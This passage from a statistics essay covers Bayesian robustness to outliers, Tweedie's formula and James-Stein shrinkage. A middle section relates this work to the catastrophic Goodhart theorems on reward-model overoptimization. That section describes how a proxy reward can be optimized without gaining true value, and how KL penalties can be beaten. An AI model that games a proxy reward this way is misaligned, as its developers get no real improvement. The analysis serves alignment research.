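The first column grows in a straight line because each extra degree on the thermometer adds 0.64 to the estimate. The line is straight because the prior is normal, but the estimate would keep rising with the reading under other priors too. O'Hagan showed in 1979 that with normal errors, no prior leads the observer to reject an extreme reading.

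With error variance σ², raising the reading by one unit multiplies the likelihood at v, and therefore the posterior density, by exp(v/σ²), up to a constant. Because exp(v/σ²) increases with v, a higher reading always moves probability towards higher true values. If the prior sets no upper limit on V, the posterior mean grows without limit as the reading rises.

A thin-tailed prior slows the rise of the posterior mean but cannot stop it. Suppose the prior density is proportional to exp(−v⁴/4), which falls far faster than a normal density, and the errors have variance 1. The most probable true value v for a reading u then solves v³ + v = u. This value is 2 for a reading of 10 and 10 for a reading of 1,010, so it grows roughly like the cube root of the reading. Meeden and Isaacson (1977) derived growth rates of this kind for a wider family of distributions that includes the normal in *Approximate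 Behavior of the Posterior Distribution for a Large Observation*, and found that the rate depends on the prior's tail.

### Double exponential errors and bounded influence

The middle column levels off. To see why, take a standard normal prior and a double exponential error with rate r, whose density is proportional to exp(−r|x|). For any true value below the reading, the error is u − v and the likelihood is proportional to exp(−ru) × exp(rv). The reading appears only in the first factor, which is the same for every v and therefore cancels. What remains is

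posterior density of v ∝ exp(−v²/2) × exp(rv) ∝ exp(−(v − r)²/2)

For v below u, this is a normal density with mean r and variance 1. As the reading grows, the probability above u goes to zero, so in the limit the posterior is the prior shifted upwards by r.

If the prior has variance s², the shift is rs². A double exponential error with standard deviation 3 has a rate r of √2/3, or about 0.47. With s² = 16, the shift is about 7.5, which gives the 27.5 in the table.

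Statisticians call this bounded influence. The instrument's precision still matters, because halving the error's standard deviation doubles r, and the householder's estimate would then level off at 35.1 instead of 27.5.

Pericchi and Sansó (1995), in *A Note on Bounded Influence in Bayesian Analysis*, proved a companion to Dawid's theorem, showing that for priors and likelihoods of this sort an outlier's influence on the posterior moments is bounded but doesn't vanish. Pericchi had already encountered the phenomenon with the heavier tail in the prior. Choy and Smith (1997), in *On Robust Analysis of a Normal Location Parameter*, recount that Pericchi and Smith had studied normal errors with a double exponential or a t prior.

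A double exponential prior has a bounded influence on the estimate. If the prior has scale c (the reciprocal of the rate) and the errors have variance σ², the estimate for a very high reading is the reading minus σ²/c. For a householder whose double exponential prior has a standard deviation of 4, the estimate is 3.2 degrees below the reading, whether the reading is 60 or 600.

This fixed deduction increases the expected error when the true value really is extreme. Kulkarni, DasGupta and Vidakovic (2026), in *Horseshoe-Type Shrinkage from Ratio-Generated Priors*, give the expected squared error in that case as σ² + σ⁴/c², compared with σ² for someone who believes the reading. In the thermometer example, the two figures are 19.1 and 9. They study how to recover signals in which most components are close to zero and a few are large, so they want a prior that shrinks the small components but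 leaves the large ones nearly unchanged. A prior with a power-law tail does this because its deduction approaches zero as the reading grows.

### Tweedie's formula

The values in the t column rise to a peak and then fall back. A short formula gives the rate at which they fall. It is named after the statistician Maurice Tweedie, though *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) traces the first report of it to Robbins in 1956. Frank Dyson had introduced the same correction in 1926.

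Let p(u) be the overall density of scores, which is the integral of g(v) f(u − v) over all v. Suppose the prior is normal with mean m and variance s². Substituting x = u − v turns the integral into one of g(u − x) f(x) over all x, which we can differentiate with respect to u. The slope of a normal density is −(v − m)/s² times the density itself, so

p′(u) = −(1/s²) ∫ (v − m) g(v) f(u − v) dv

Dividing by p(u) turns the integral into the posterior mean of V − m. Rearranged, this is Tweedie's formula for a normal prior:

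E[V | U = u] = m − s² × (slope of log p at u)

We could equally have differentiated f instead of g, which brings in the pull, the slope of log f with its sign reversed:

E[V | U = u] = m + s² × (average pull of the error, given u)

All three columns of the table follow from this line. With normal errors the pull grows in proportion to the error, so the estimate grows with the reading. The double exponential has a constant pull of r, and the estimate can never move by more than rs². For t errors with a degrees of freedom and standard scale, the pull of an error x is (a + 1)x/(a + x²), which is close to (a + 1)/x when x is large. Nearly all of an extreme reading is error, so x is close to u, and

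E[V | U = u] ≈ m + (a + 1)s²/u

where u is measured from the prior mean. The householder's reading of 60 is 40 degrees above hers, which gives 4 × 16/40, or 1.6 degrees. The exact figure is 1.7.

The approximation does not depend on the scale of the errors. Rescaling a t distribution barely changes how strongly a distant reading pulls the estimate, which is why doubling the precision of an instrument with Cauchy errors moved the estimate by only about 0.01. The approximation does depend on the prior variance, so the reading shifts the estimate more when the observer starts with a vaguer prior.

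In Dawid's proof, the ratio of the density of scores to the error density tends to 1, but the two densities can still have quite different slopes if one of them has small ripples. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore also assume that x times the slope of log f tends to −(a + 1), a smoothness condition that t distributions meet.

They state their result for the reverse case, where the errors are normal and the prior is heavy-tailed. The estimate is then the reading minus (a + 1)σ²/u, where a is now the tail index of the prior. For the householder with the t prior, the correction is 9 × 4/40, or 0.9 degrees below the reading of 60, which gives her estimate of 59.1.

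### Where good news turns bad

With t errors, the householder's estimate of the afternoon temperature peaks at about 25 degrees, when the thermometer shows a little under 33. Each further degree on the thermometer lowers the estimate. Cunningham gives the example of a biography in which each detail makes the subject seem more impressive, until the reader starts to doubt the biographer.

He also uses Tweedie's formula to locate the turning point. If one part of a sum is normal, the expected value of that part falls wherever the log density of the sum, log p, is convex, meaning that its slope is increasing. In the far tail of a t distribution, log p falls more and more slowly, so its slope rises towards zero and the estimate of V falls towards m.

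The formula is practical because the error distribution enters it only through p, which can be estimated from the scores themselves. Suppose the traveller with thousands of towns knows that true temperatures are normal with mean 20 and variance 16, but knows only that the thermometers' errors are independent of the temperatures. She counts the towns at each reading. If there are 10% fewer at 41 degrees than at 40, the slope of log p there is about −0.105, and the average true temperature in those towns is about 20 + 16 × 0.105, or 21.7. If the errors were normal with standard deviation 3, the count would fall by 56% and the average would be 33.1.

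Statisticians more often apply the formula the other way round, when they know the noise is normal and don't want to assume a prior. The estimate is then u + σ² × (slope of log p at u). *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* uses it to correct the largest few of many estimates, which are likely to be much too high. In both uses, the correction depends on the slope of a histogram's tail, which contains few observations, so it is least reliable for the most extreme scores.

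### When the prior has a power-law tail too

Tweedie's formula requires one part of the sum to be normal. If both parts have power-law tails, the posterior mean includes a further contribution that can outweigh the rest.

Suppose that far out the error density is A/x^(a + 1) and the prior density is B/v^(b + 1), so that a and b are the tail indices. An extreme reading u that is nearly all error has a density of about f(u), and one that is nearly all true value has a density of about g(u). The odds that the true value is near the reading are therefore about

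g(u)/f(u) = (B/A) × u^(a − b)

If b is greater than a, these odds shrink to zero and the posterior distribution converges to the prior. But in that unlikely case the true value is about u, so its contribution to the mean is the probability multiplied by u:

(B/A) × u^(1 + a − b)

The contribution shrinks only if b is greater than a + 1. If b equals a + 1, it stays constant, as it did with 2 degrees of freedom against 1. If b lies between a and a + 1, it grows without limit while the associated probability goes to zero.

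Suppose the errors follow a t distribution with 2 degrees of freedom and the prior is a t distribution with 2.5, both centred on 0 and with standard scale. The ratio B/A of the prior's tail constant to the error's is then about 1.8. For a large observation u, the odds that the parameter is large rather than the error are about 1.8/√u, so the posterior mean grows like 1.8√u.

| Reading | Probability that the true value is near the reading | Posterior mean | Posterior median |
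|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 15 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 1.8% | 177 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.18% | 1,795 | 0.002 |

By the last row, the observer is 99.8% sure that the reading is an error, and her median has almost returned to the prior median. But if V is a payoff in dollars and she cares only about expected value, she should pay up to $1,795 for it. She will nearly always lose most of that money, even though her calculation is correct. The two models agree about almost every afternoon, asset or town she could meet, but the price depends on her prior for one case in 550.

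That makes the mean fragile here. If she capped V at 1,000, a reading of a million would leave her mean at about zero, even though the cap excludes values with a total prior probability of only about 23 in a billion. She could not learn whether the cap was right from any realistic amount of data about ordinary cases.

### Conditions for the mean to return

Dawid's 1973 paper covered expectations as well as distributions, as its title suggests. His proof bounds the integrand by k(v) g(v), where k(v) is the strongest evidence that any reading could provide for v over 0. For the mean, the integrand has an extra factor of v, so the condition becomes

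∫ |v| k(v) g(v) dv < ∞

With power-law tails, k(v) grows like v^(a + 1), and the integral is finite only if b is greater than a + 2. This condition is stricter than necessary by one degree of freedom. Fan and Berger (1992) dealt with the case of two t distributions in *Behaviour of the Posterior Distribution and Inferences for a Normal Mean*.

Desgagné and Angers gave the general condition in 2007. Their theorem covers the posterior expectation of any function w(V) whose prior expectation is finite and for which |w(v)| g(v) is bounded. If the error density meets their requirements for rejection, the expectation of w(V) returns to its prior value when

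w(v) g(v)/f(v) → 0

in the tail where the conflict lies. Setting w(v) = 1 recovers the condition for the distribution, and w(v) = v gives the condition for the mean, which for power-law tails is b > a + 1, the same gap that Kwa and colleagues require for catastrophic Goodhart.

Each higher moment requires one more degree of freedom. With 2 degrees of freedom for the errors and 3.5 for the prior, the posterior mean returns to the prior mean, and its excess falls like 1/√u, but the posterior variance grows like √u. An observer who reports the posterior mean and standard deviation would therefore give an estimate close to the prior mean, with a standard deviation that grows with u.

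The gap between the conditions matters most when there is one extreme score and one heavy-tailed prior. It makes no difference in an example from Desgagné and Angers, in which a portfolio manager combines his own forecast of tomorrow's return on a stock index with those of ten experts. He models all eleven sources with t distributions that have 10 degrees of freedom and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Ten of the sources lie between −2% and 2% and average zero. As the eleventh moves outwards, the posterior mean rises until that source is at about 3%, then falls back towards zero. The combined density of the ten sources that agree falls as v^−110 and the outlier's density falls as v^−11, so an extra factor of v does not affect which source is rejected.

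## The catastrophic Goodhart theorem beside the older results

The same gap of more than one between tail indices turned up again in research on AI. Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, was planning a post called "Heavy-tailed error implies hackable proxy". For its main argument he needed to know which independent variables V and X, both with mean zero, satisfy

E[V | V + X > t] → 0 as t → ∞

This limit describes a case of threshold selection, in which someone keeps only the options that score above t. As she raises t, the average true value of the options she keeps becomes no better than if she had picked at random. Kwa and Drake Thomas had spent about five person-days on a messy proof without finishing it, and a textbook had no result that quite fitted, so Kwa asked online whether the limit was a standard result in statistics.

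Dawid published his theorem in 1973, and O'Hagan and Pericchi reviewed the work that followed from it in 2012, but those papers are about conflicting sources of information and don't involve selection or optimization. A researcher who co-wrote *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* said that his team had also met the effect, but had worked out only the case where the error is not heavy-tailed. Kwa and Thomas finished the proof themselves and posted it in 2023 as *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, noting that they hadn't seen its results elsewhere in the literature. It became Theorem 5 of their 2024 paper with Adrià Garriga-Alonso.

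### Theorem 5 and its four regions

Kwa and colleagues assume that V and X are independent, that V has a finite mean and that X is subexponential, so that a very large sum of two errors is nearly always due to one of them. They also assume that the tail of V is lighter than that of X by more than a factor of t. For some p > 1,

t^p × P(V > t)/P(X > t) → 0

Then E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V].

The proof starts from the distribution of V among the selected options. An option with true value v passes the threshold if its error is at least t − v, so the density of V after selection is proportional to g(v) × P(X > t − v). Dividing by P(X > t), which doesn't depend on v, gives each true value the weight

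Q(v) = P(X > t − v)/P(X > t)

Q has the same role as the ratio f(u − v)/f(u) in Dawid's proof. If Q were 1 everywhere, selection would leave the distribution of V unchanged. Q is 1 at v = 0 and increases with v, so the proof has to show that the increase doesn't matter in the limit.

To do so, Kwa and colleagues split the range of true values at −h, h and t − h, where h grows slowly with t. For a power-law error, h could be the square root of t. With a tail index of 3 and a threshold t of 10,000, h is 100, and Q stays between 0.97 and 1.03 for all true values between −100 and 100.

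- Below −h, the weight is less than 1, and a variable with a finite mean has little of that mean so far out.
- Between −h and h, the weight is close to 1, so V keeps its original distribution. Nearly all of the selected options are here.
- Between h and t − h, both the true value and the error must be moderately large. Subexponential errors make such a combination rare, with a probability that is small even compared with P(X > t)/t. Since V is below t here, the region adds almost nothing to the mean.
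- Above t − h, the true value alone nearly reaches the threshold. The mean is most at risk here, because V is huge, and the assumption about t^p exists to control this region.

Dawid bounded the whole integrand with one function that doesn't depend on the reading. The proof of the catastrophic Goodhart theorem splits the integral into four regions and bounds each one separately, using lemmas from Foss, Korshunov and Zachary's textbook on subexponential distributions.

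The t^p condition is slightly stronger than the proof needs. The proof still works if the part of V's mean that comes from values above t shrinks faster than P(X > t).

### From one reading to every reading above a threshold

Dawid's observer sees a reading of exactly u, whereas Kwa's selector knows only that the score is at least t. The second situation is an average over the first. If p(u) is the overall density of scores,

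E[V | U ≥ t] = ∫ E[V | U = u] p(u) du / ∫ p(u) du

with both integrals running from t to infinity. Suppose that the posterior mean E[V | U = u] tends to the prior mean as u grows. Beyond some point, every posterior mean is then within ε of the prior mean, and so is any weighted average of them. The posterior mean's return to the prior mean therefore implies catastrophic Goodhart.

Desgagné and Angers had already given conditions for that return in 2007. For errors in their class, Theorem 5 follows from their result by the short argument above. For subexponential errors in general, the closest match is Andrade and Omey's theorem, which covers the posterior distribution but not its mean.

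The converse does not hold. Suppose a digital thermometer sometimes adds a multiple of 100 degrees, and the size of the multiple has a power-law tail. True temperatures are normal with mean 20 and standard deviation 4, as before. A reading of 523 then means 23 degrees, and a reading of 515 means 15. The posterior mean does not converge as the reading grows, because the last two digits remain informative however large the reading is. But the average true temperature over all readings of at least t tends to 20 as t grows, because those readings include all the possible last digits.

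Kwa and colleagues' Theorem 5 covers this thermometer, but Dawid's theorem does not, because the thermometer's error has no density. Theorem 5 doesn't require one for the error, though its proof does assume a density for V, which Kwa and colleagues suspect is unnecessary. The same would be true of an error whose density had narrow spikes at every multiple of 100. Dawid's theorem requires the error's density to flatten out, whereas selection only requires its tail probability to flatten out, and adding up everything above t smooths away the spikes.

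| | A score of exactly u | All scores of at least t |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on a true value v | g(v) × f(u − v) | g(v) × P(X ≥ t − v) |
| What must become flat | Density of the error | Tail probability of the error |
| Distribution returns to the prior if | g(v)/f(v) → 0 | P(V > t)/P(X > t) → 0 |
| Mean returns if | v × g(v)/f(v) → 0 | (part of V's mean from values above t)/P(X > t) → 0 |
| The same for power laws | b > a + 1 | b > a + 1 |

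The last row follows from the ratio in Theorem 5. If the error has tail index a and the true value has tail index b, this ratio behaves like t^(p + a − b), which tends to zero for some p > 1 exactly when b > a + 1.

When the gap is smaller than that, raising the selection threshold keeps increasing the average true value of the selected options. In the earlier example with indices of 2 and 2.5, the posterior mean for a reading of 10,000 was 177. Among all options that score at least 10,000, the average true value is about 236. This average grows with the square root of the threshold, even though 98 or 99 of every 100 selected options score that high because of error. At the border, with Cauchy errors and a t prior with 2 degrees of freedom, the posterior mean and the average among selected options both level off at π (about 3.1) above the prior mean.

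When the prior is normal, Tweedie's formula has a counterpart for thresholds. The same derivation, with P(X ≥ t − v) in place of f(u − v), gives

E[V | U ≥ t] = m + s² × p(t)/P(U ≥ t)

The ratio p(t)/P(U ≥ t) is the hazard rate of the scores. It is roughly the share of qualifying towns that lie within one degree of the threshold, as long as that share is small. With normal errors, the hazard rate is 0.66 at a threshold of 35, which gives the traveller's average of 30.5, and it rises without limit as the threshold rises. With double exponential errors, it levels off at 0.47, and the average levels off at 27.5, as the posterior mean did. With the t errors, it is 0.077 at a threshold of 60, so the average is only 21.2, and it falls towards zero at higher thresholds.

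Kwa and colleagues do not cite Dawid, O'Hagan or Pericchi. Their theorems about KL penalties, which discourage a model from moving away from its original behaviour, have no older counterpart. The theorems show that if the score is heavy-tailed, some policies reach an arbitrarily high expected score with an arbitrarily small penalty.

### When the error has a light tail

Theorem 6 in the same paper is the optimistic half. Suppose that V and X are independent, that V has a finite mean and no upper limit, and that

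P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) → 0

Then E[V | X + V > t] grows without limit.

This follows from comparing options with true values below any level c to those with true values above c + 1. To be selected, an option in the lower group needs an error above t − c, while an error above t − c − 1 is enough for one in the upper group. When t is large, the larger error is far less likely, so the upper group far outnumbers the lower group among selected options. Because this holds for every c, the selected true values rise past any level as t grows.

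Normal errors meet the condition, so Theorem 6 corresponds to O'Hagan's 1979 result that no prior can make an observer with normal errors reject an extreme reading. Theorem 6 gives no rate, whereas Meeden and Isaacson's older work gives growth rates for the estimate and also shows that the posterior for a large observation is approximately normal around its mode.

Exponential tails fall between the two theorems. An exponential error isn't subexponential, and the ratio in Theorem 6 stays constant instead of vanishing. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out the case where the goal is uniform between 0 and 1. Once the threshold passes 1, a selected option's score exceeds it by the same amount on average whatever the option's true value, because the exponential distribution is memoryless. The density of V among the selected options is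 then proportional to exp(λv), where λ is the rate of the error, and raising the threshold further doesn't change it. This is the bounded influence of Pericchi and Sansó, applied to a bounded goal.

The height of the plateau depends on the size of the errors. The selected options have an average true value of 0.90 when the errors average a tenth of the goal's range, but only 0.58 when they average the whole range. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law because optimizing further is useless but harmless.

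### Rising and then falling

El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that with a power-law error instead of an exponential one, the average goal first rises with the threshold, then drops, and finally returns to its value without selection. The following figures come from an example in which both kinds of error are positive and have a mean of one-sixtieth, and the power law has a tail index of 2.5.

| Threshold | Average true value, exponential error | Average true value, power-law error |
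|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 1.1 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

Up to a threshold of 1, the two errors produce indistinguishable results. The damage begins once the threshold exceeds the best possible true value, because an option can then pass only if error raises its measured value. About 1 option in 60 passes a threshold of 1, and 1 in 4,900 passes 1.1.

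During the fall, the score and the goal are negatively correlated among the selected options. When the error has a power-law tail, errors above a threshold x overshoot it on average by an amount proportional to x. Options with a low true value need a larger error to be selected, so they tend to overshoot by more and score higher. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that this correlation can be as low as −0.5 and call the pattern a strong Goodhart's law.

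They also treat a goal with a power-law tail. In their theorem, the correlation among top scores turns negative whenever the error has the heavier tail. This needs correcting, because the constant in their formula has the sign they give it only if b is greater than a + 1. If b is between a and a + 1, the correlation stays positive, which fits the earlier finding that the average true value keeps growing in that range. So whether b exceeds a by more than one also determines whether the best-scoring options are better or worse than the merely good ones.

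Theorem 5 also settles El-Mhamdi and Hoang's case of a uniform goal with lognormal errors. They had no proof for it, but their numerical work suggested that the average goal rises, falls and then rises again to a new high, though they had doubts about the computation. Lognormal errors are subexponential and a bounded goal has no tail, so the average must end at one half, however it moves before then.

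A limiting result can also be misleading about finite samples. Kwa and colleagues ran simulations in which they drew N options and kept the one with the highest score, raising N from 1 to 65,536. True values had a standard deviation of 2 and most errors a standard deviation of 1, so ordinarily most of the variation in scores came from true value. With normal errors, the selected option's true value rose throughout. In five of the six combinations with t or lognormal errors, it peaked at an N of around 100 to 1,000 and then declined. In the sixth, where the errors had 5 degrees of freedom and the true values 10, it peaked only near the end of the range. With errors from a Lévy distribution, which has infinite variance, selection barely raised true value at any N.

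The authors describe these results as consistent with Theorem 5, but one of the five declines came from lognormal errors and t-distributed true values with 10 degrees of freedom, a pair to which the theorem doesn't apply. A lognormal tail eventually falls below any power law, so in the limit the true value dominates the error and its average grows without bound. If the lognormal has its standard shape, the average would not start rising until after more than 10³⁰ draws, so only the decline matters to anyone who can take just a few million.

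El-Mhamdi and Hoang believed their paper was the first to link Goodhart's law mathematically to the tail of the error. Kwa and Thomas had posted their proof the year before, although El-Mhamdi and Hoang say their own paper had stalled over a mention of YouTube while one of them worked at Google. Their claim to be first holds at most for work that uses the name "Goodhart". Their reference list, like that of Majka and El-Mhamdi a year later, contains nothing by Dawid, O'Hagan or Pericchi.

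### When the error depends on the true value

All of the theorems so far assume that the error is independent of the true value. That assumption gives the selector a guarantee, which *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* proves in a few lines. Options with a higher true value are more likely to pass any given threshold, so the selected options are never worse on average than the unselected ones. (The guarantee is for thresholds only. A reading of 515 on the faulty digital thermometer still means a cool day.)

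One commenter therefore thought the word "catastrophic" too strong, because at worst the selector ends up back at the starting point. A company might read the theorem as proof that optimization cannot do harm. Kwa replied that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model losing one skill while it learns another. He added that if alignment training produces a model with no more true value than the original, its developer has a serious problem.

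Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, objected to the assumption of independent errors. People usually worry about Goodhart's law because a proxy that works in familiar conditions fails in others. Smiling faces indicate happy people in ordinary life, but not in a world that contains far more lifeless replicas of faces than people. A clever expert can usually judge a research proposal, but perhaps not one written to manipulate him. Neither failure resembles random noise added to the truth. Kwa did not dispute the importance of such cases, and in his reply about the name he wrote that he considered changes at extreme values the more important problem overall, but that other researchers had already formalized them. He and Thomas wanted to know whether a proxy could fail even when its errors were independent.

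Dependence doesn't always make matters worse, though. Another commenter correctly suspected that the theorem would fail for elliptical distributions, in which the joint density of V and X depends only on a weighted sum of their squares. Such variables can have heavy tails, but many of them arise when value and error share one random variance. Given that variance, both are normal, and the best estimate of the value is a fixed fraction of the score. The fraction is the same for every variance, so averaging over the variance doesn't change it. For the householder it would be 64% of the surprise, even at a reading of 60 or 600. An outlier in de Finetti's model was evidence only about its own variance, but when the variance is shared, an extreme score is evidence that value and error are both unusually variable.

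Majka and El-Mhamdi tie the variance to the goal instead. In a simple version of their model, the true value V is exponential with mean 1, and the error has the tail

P(X > x | V = v) = exp(−v(x^a − 1)) for x ≥ 1

Options with a low true value thus have widely scattered errors, and options with a high one have errors close to 1. Averaged over V, the tail probability is 1/x^a, an ordinary power law. If we learn that the error exceeds x, we multiply the density exp(−v) by the tail above and get exp(−v × x^a), so V is now exponential with mean 1/x^a. An extreme score is almost always due to the error, and a huge error is evidence of a low true value. With a equal to 3, options that score above 30 have an average true value of about 1/27,000, compared with 1 for all options. In the limit the average falls to zero, the lowest value V can take.

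As in de Finetti's model, the variance is unknown, but here it also gives information about the goal. De Finetti could discard an outlier and lose little, whereas here a larger outlier is evidence of a lower true value. The effect of the tail index is also reversed, because a lighter-tailed error (a larger a) makes the true value fall faster.

The errors in this example are larger on average for bad options, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already shown that such bias isn't necessary for this kind of failure. In their worst case, the error has mean zero and the same variance at every true value, and only the heaviness of its tail varies. Its density falls like the inverse fifth power of the error for the best options, approaching the inverse fourth power as the options get worse. The goal has no lower limit, and its average goes to minus infinity as the threshold rises.

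Heavy tails aren't necessary for selection to lower the true value either. Majka and El-Mhamdi's analysis of jointly normal variables rules out this harm by assuming that the true value V has a larger variance than the error X. Without that assumption, it can occur. If V has variance 1, X has variance 4 and their covariance is −1.5, then by their formula the average true value falls by a quarter of a point for every point added to the threshold.

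### A counterexample and its limit

Kwa and Thomas had expected similar results to hold when independence was considerably relaxed. For example, they thought it plausible that catastrophic Goodhart can't occur if V is well behaved and the error X is light-tailed at every value of V. Kwa then found that even if such an error is also unbiased, the average true value, E[V | X + V ≥ t], need not grow without limit as t increases. In his counterexample, V is standard normal, and the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. He wrote that he thought the limit was 0, and the footnote in the 2024 paper gives this limit without the hedge.

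The limit is 1. A score can exceed a large t in two ways. Either V exceeds t by itself, with a probability of about exp(−t²/2), or V lies between −1 and 1 and the error makes up the rest, with a probability of about exp(−t²/8). The second is far more likely, so selection does confine V to the interval. But within the interval, a higher V requires a smaller error, so the weight on v contains a factor of about exp(tv/4). This factor becomes steeper as t grows, which concentrates V near 1. The average true value is about 0.77 at a threshold of 20 and 0.96 at a threshold of 100.

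Most of Kwa's point still holds after the correction. If the same normal error applied at every true value, the average would grow without limit, by Theorem 6. Removing the error from the best options makes the measurement more accurate but caps the average at 1. As Kwa put it, the success of light-tailed errors is fragile, since it relies on good options being overrated as much as mediocre ones. A limit of 1 is still better than the 0 expected from choosing at random, so the example isn't catastrophic Goodhart as the authors define it. But if the interval is moved so that only options with V between −2 and −1 have errors, the limit is −1, which is worse than random, even though the error is unbiased and light-tailed throughout.

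These examples prove that dependence can produce almost any result, but they don't show which results are typical. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, draw a stronger conclusion from the same mathematics. They argue that the gap between what developers intend and what a model learns is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a good outcome, that optimization plausibly makes things worse by default, and that AI development therefore needs a limit on optimization set in advance. The theorems don't support the claim about the default. Independent errors can waste the selector's effort but cannot leave her worse off than choosing at random, and for dependent errors the literature offers constructed cases but no measure of how common they are.

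A researcher who co-wrote *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* answered Kwa's original question. He doubted that heavy tails were the main reason true quality falls when a reward model is optimized too hard, and thought it much more likely that the noise wasn't independent. Kwa and colleagues later reached a similar view. The reward models they tested appeared to have light tails, and independent light-tailed errors would not have produced the declines in those earlier experiments, so they proposed dependence between error and true value as the explanation.

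## Discarding the prior: Roberto Clemente's batting average and borrowed controls in clinical trials

If the prior has a heavy tail and the error doesn't, the estimate follows the data when the two conflict sharply. Statisticians choose this arrangement when they trust a measurement more than the background information. They have used it for a set of baseball batting averages from 1970 and for clinical trials that reuse control patients from earlier studies.

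### Eighteen batters

Early in the 1970 season, the statistician Carl Morris collected the batting averages (hits divided by attempts, or "at-bats") of 18 major-league players who had each batted 45 times. Roberto Clemente of Pittsburgh led with 18 hits, an average of 0.400. The group averaged 0.265. Morris and Bradley Efron used these figures to predict each player's average for the rest of the season.

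The obvious prediction is the player's own average so far, but 45 at-bats involve a lot of luck. Luck alone would give such averages a standard deviation of 0.066, and the 18 averages had a standard deviation of 0.070, so most of the differences between players were probably luck. The James-Stein estimator therefore moves every average towards the group average, M:

estimate = M + B × (x − M), where B = 1 − 15σ²/S

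Here x is the player's average, σ² is the variance due to luck, S is the sum of the 18 squared differences from M, and 15 is the number of players minus 3. For these players B is 0.21, so the estimator removes 79% of each player's difference from M. The estimator is the posterior mean under a normal prior whose centre and variance come from the data.

In *The Future of Indirect Evidence*, Efron (2010) calls the theorem behind this estimator the most striking result of post-war statistics. With four or more normal measurements, the estimator has a lower expected total squared error than the measurements do, whatever the true values are. For the 18 batters, its total squared error was less than a third of the error from using each batter's own early average.

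The theorem applies only to the total, though, not to each player. The estimator predicted 0.294 for Clemente, who hit 0.346 over his remaining 367 at-bats. Baseball fans already knew that he was an unusually good hitter, and Efron called this difficulty the Clemente problem. He and Morris had included Clemente deliberately. *Partial exchangeability of the prior via shuffling* (2014) quotes them as wanting at least one extreme case, which they expected the method to handle less well.

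That paper also covers the case where Clemente starts with 20 hits instead of 18. James-Stein then adjusts every average less, because his higher average increases S. By the formula above, it removes 68% of each difference instead of 79%. Luck therefore affects the other 17 estimates more, and Clemente still loses about two-thirds of his lead.

### Limiting the pull

Efron and Morris proposed a remedy in the early 1970s, the limited translation estimator. It follows James-Stein but never moves a player's average by more than a fixed amount. With a limit of one standard deviation of chance variation, which is 0.066, Clemente's estimate would be 0.400 − 0.066, or 0.334.

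Pericchi and Perez (2026), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, call this clever but ad hoc. They obtain similar behaviour from Bayes' theorem by changing the prior for the players' abilities. As with the householder's thermometer, the pull of a normal prior grows without limit as a player's average moves away from the prior's centre, while that of a double exponential prior levels off, much like limited translation, and that of a Cauchy prior eventually fades. Giving the normal prior a larger variance would not help, because it would reduce the pull on all players, including the ordinary ones, in the same proportion.

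They also show that a heavier tail is equivalent to a different view of what mistakes cost. Suppose an analyst keeps the normal prior but multiplies the squared error for a player of ability v by a weight w(v). Her best estimate is then

E[w(V) × V | data] / E[w(V) | data]

If w(v) is the Cauchy density divided by the normal density, multiplying it by the normal prior gives the Cauchy density, so the estimate equals the posterior mean under a Cauchy prior. An analyst would therefore get the same estimates whether she chose the heavier tail because she thinks exceptional players are more common or because she cares more about misjudging them.

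The table compares their predictions. Mean squared errors are multiplied by 1,000, and the last column leaves out Clemente's contribution. The James-Stein figure for him is 0.290 here rather than 0.294 because Pericchi and Perez first transform the averages to make the chance variation closer to normally distributed.

| Method | Estimate for Clemente (actual 0.346) | Error, all 18 players | Error, other 17 |
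|---|---|---|---|
| Player's own early average | 0.400 | 4.18 | 4.26 |
| Group average for everyone | 0.265 | 1.35 | 1.04 |
| James-Stein | 0.290 | 1.20 | 1.08 |
| Double exponential prior | 0.304 | 1.19 | 1.15 |
| Cauchy prior, fixed scale | 0.314 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| Cauchy prior, with a prior on its scale | 0.291 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Cauchy prior, with a prior on its squared scale | 0.309 | 1.12 | 1.10 |

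Pericchi and Perez conclude that heavy tails have two benefits, a fairer estimate for Clemente and an overall error 5% to 7% lower than James-Stein's. But the last column shows that with the fixed-scale Cauchy prior, Clemente accounts for the whole improvement, and the error for the other 17 players is about 6% higher than under James-Stein. Thurman Munson, for example, started at 0.178 and finished at 0.316. His bad start had more weight under the heavier-tailed prior, so his estimate was 0.238, compared with 0.245 under James-Stein. The model with the lowest overall error barely changes Clemente's estimate and does better mainly by pulling ordinary players' estimates harder towards the group.

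Clemente's early average was also a weak test of the priors' tails. It was just under two standard deviations above the group average, about where you would expect the best of 18 players drawn from a single bell curve. The double exponential prior in the article limits the pull toward the group average to 2.0 standard deviations of luck, and he was only 1.97 above it, so the limit never applied. The choice of prior matters more for how plausible his true ability was. On the article's figures, the probability that a player's true ability is 0.346 or better is about 1 in 110 under the normal prior and about 1 in 11 under the Cauchy prior.

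Two standard measures of model fit favoured the normal prior, but by much less than their standard errors. Pericchi and Perez treat this as evidence against the measures, because the 80% prediction intervals from the Cauchy models contained Clemente's final average and those from the other models did not. But Clemente is only one player, and Efron and Morris had picked him because he was exceptional. Eighteen batters are too few to determine which tail is right, so a heavy tail needs some other justification.

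### Borrowing control patients

In *Rejoinder*, his reply to commentators, Efron (2010) conceded that nobody cares much about 40-year-old batting averages, but he thought that pulling "the Clemente of drugs" down from 0.400 to 0.294 might be less acceptable.

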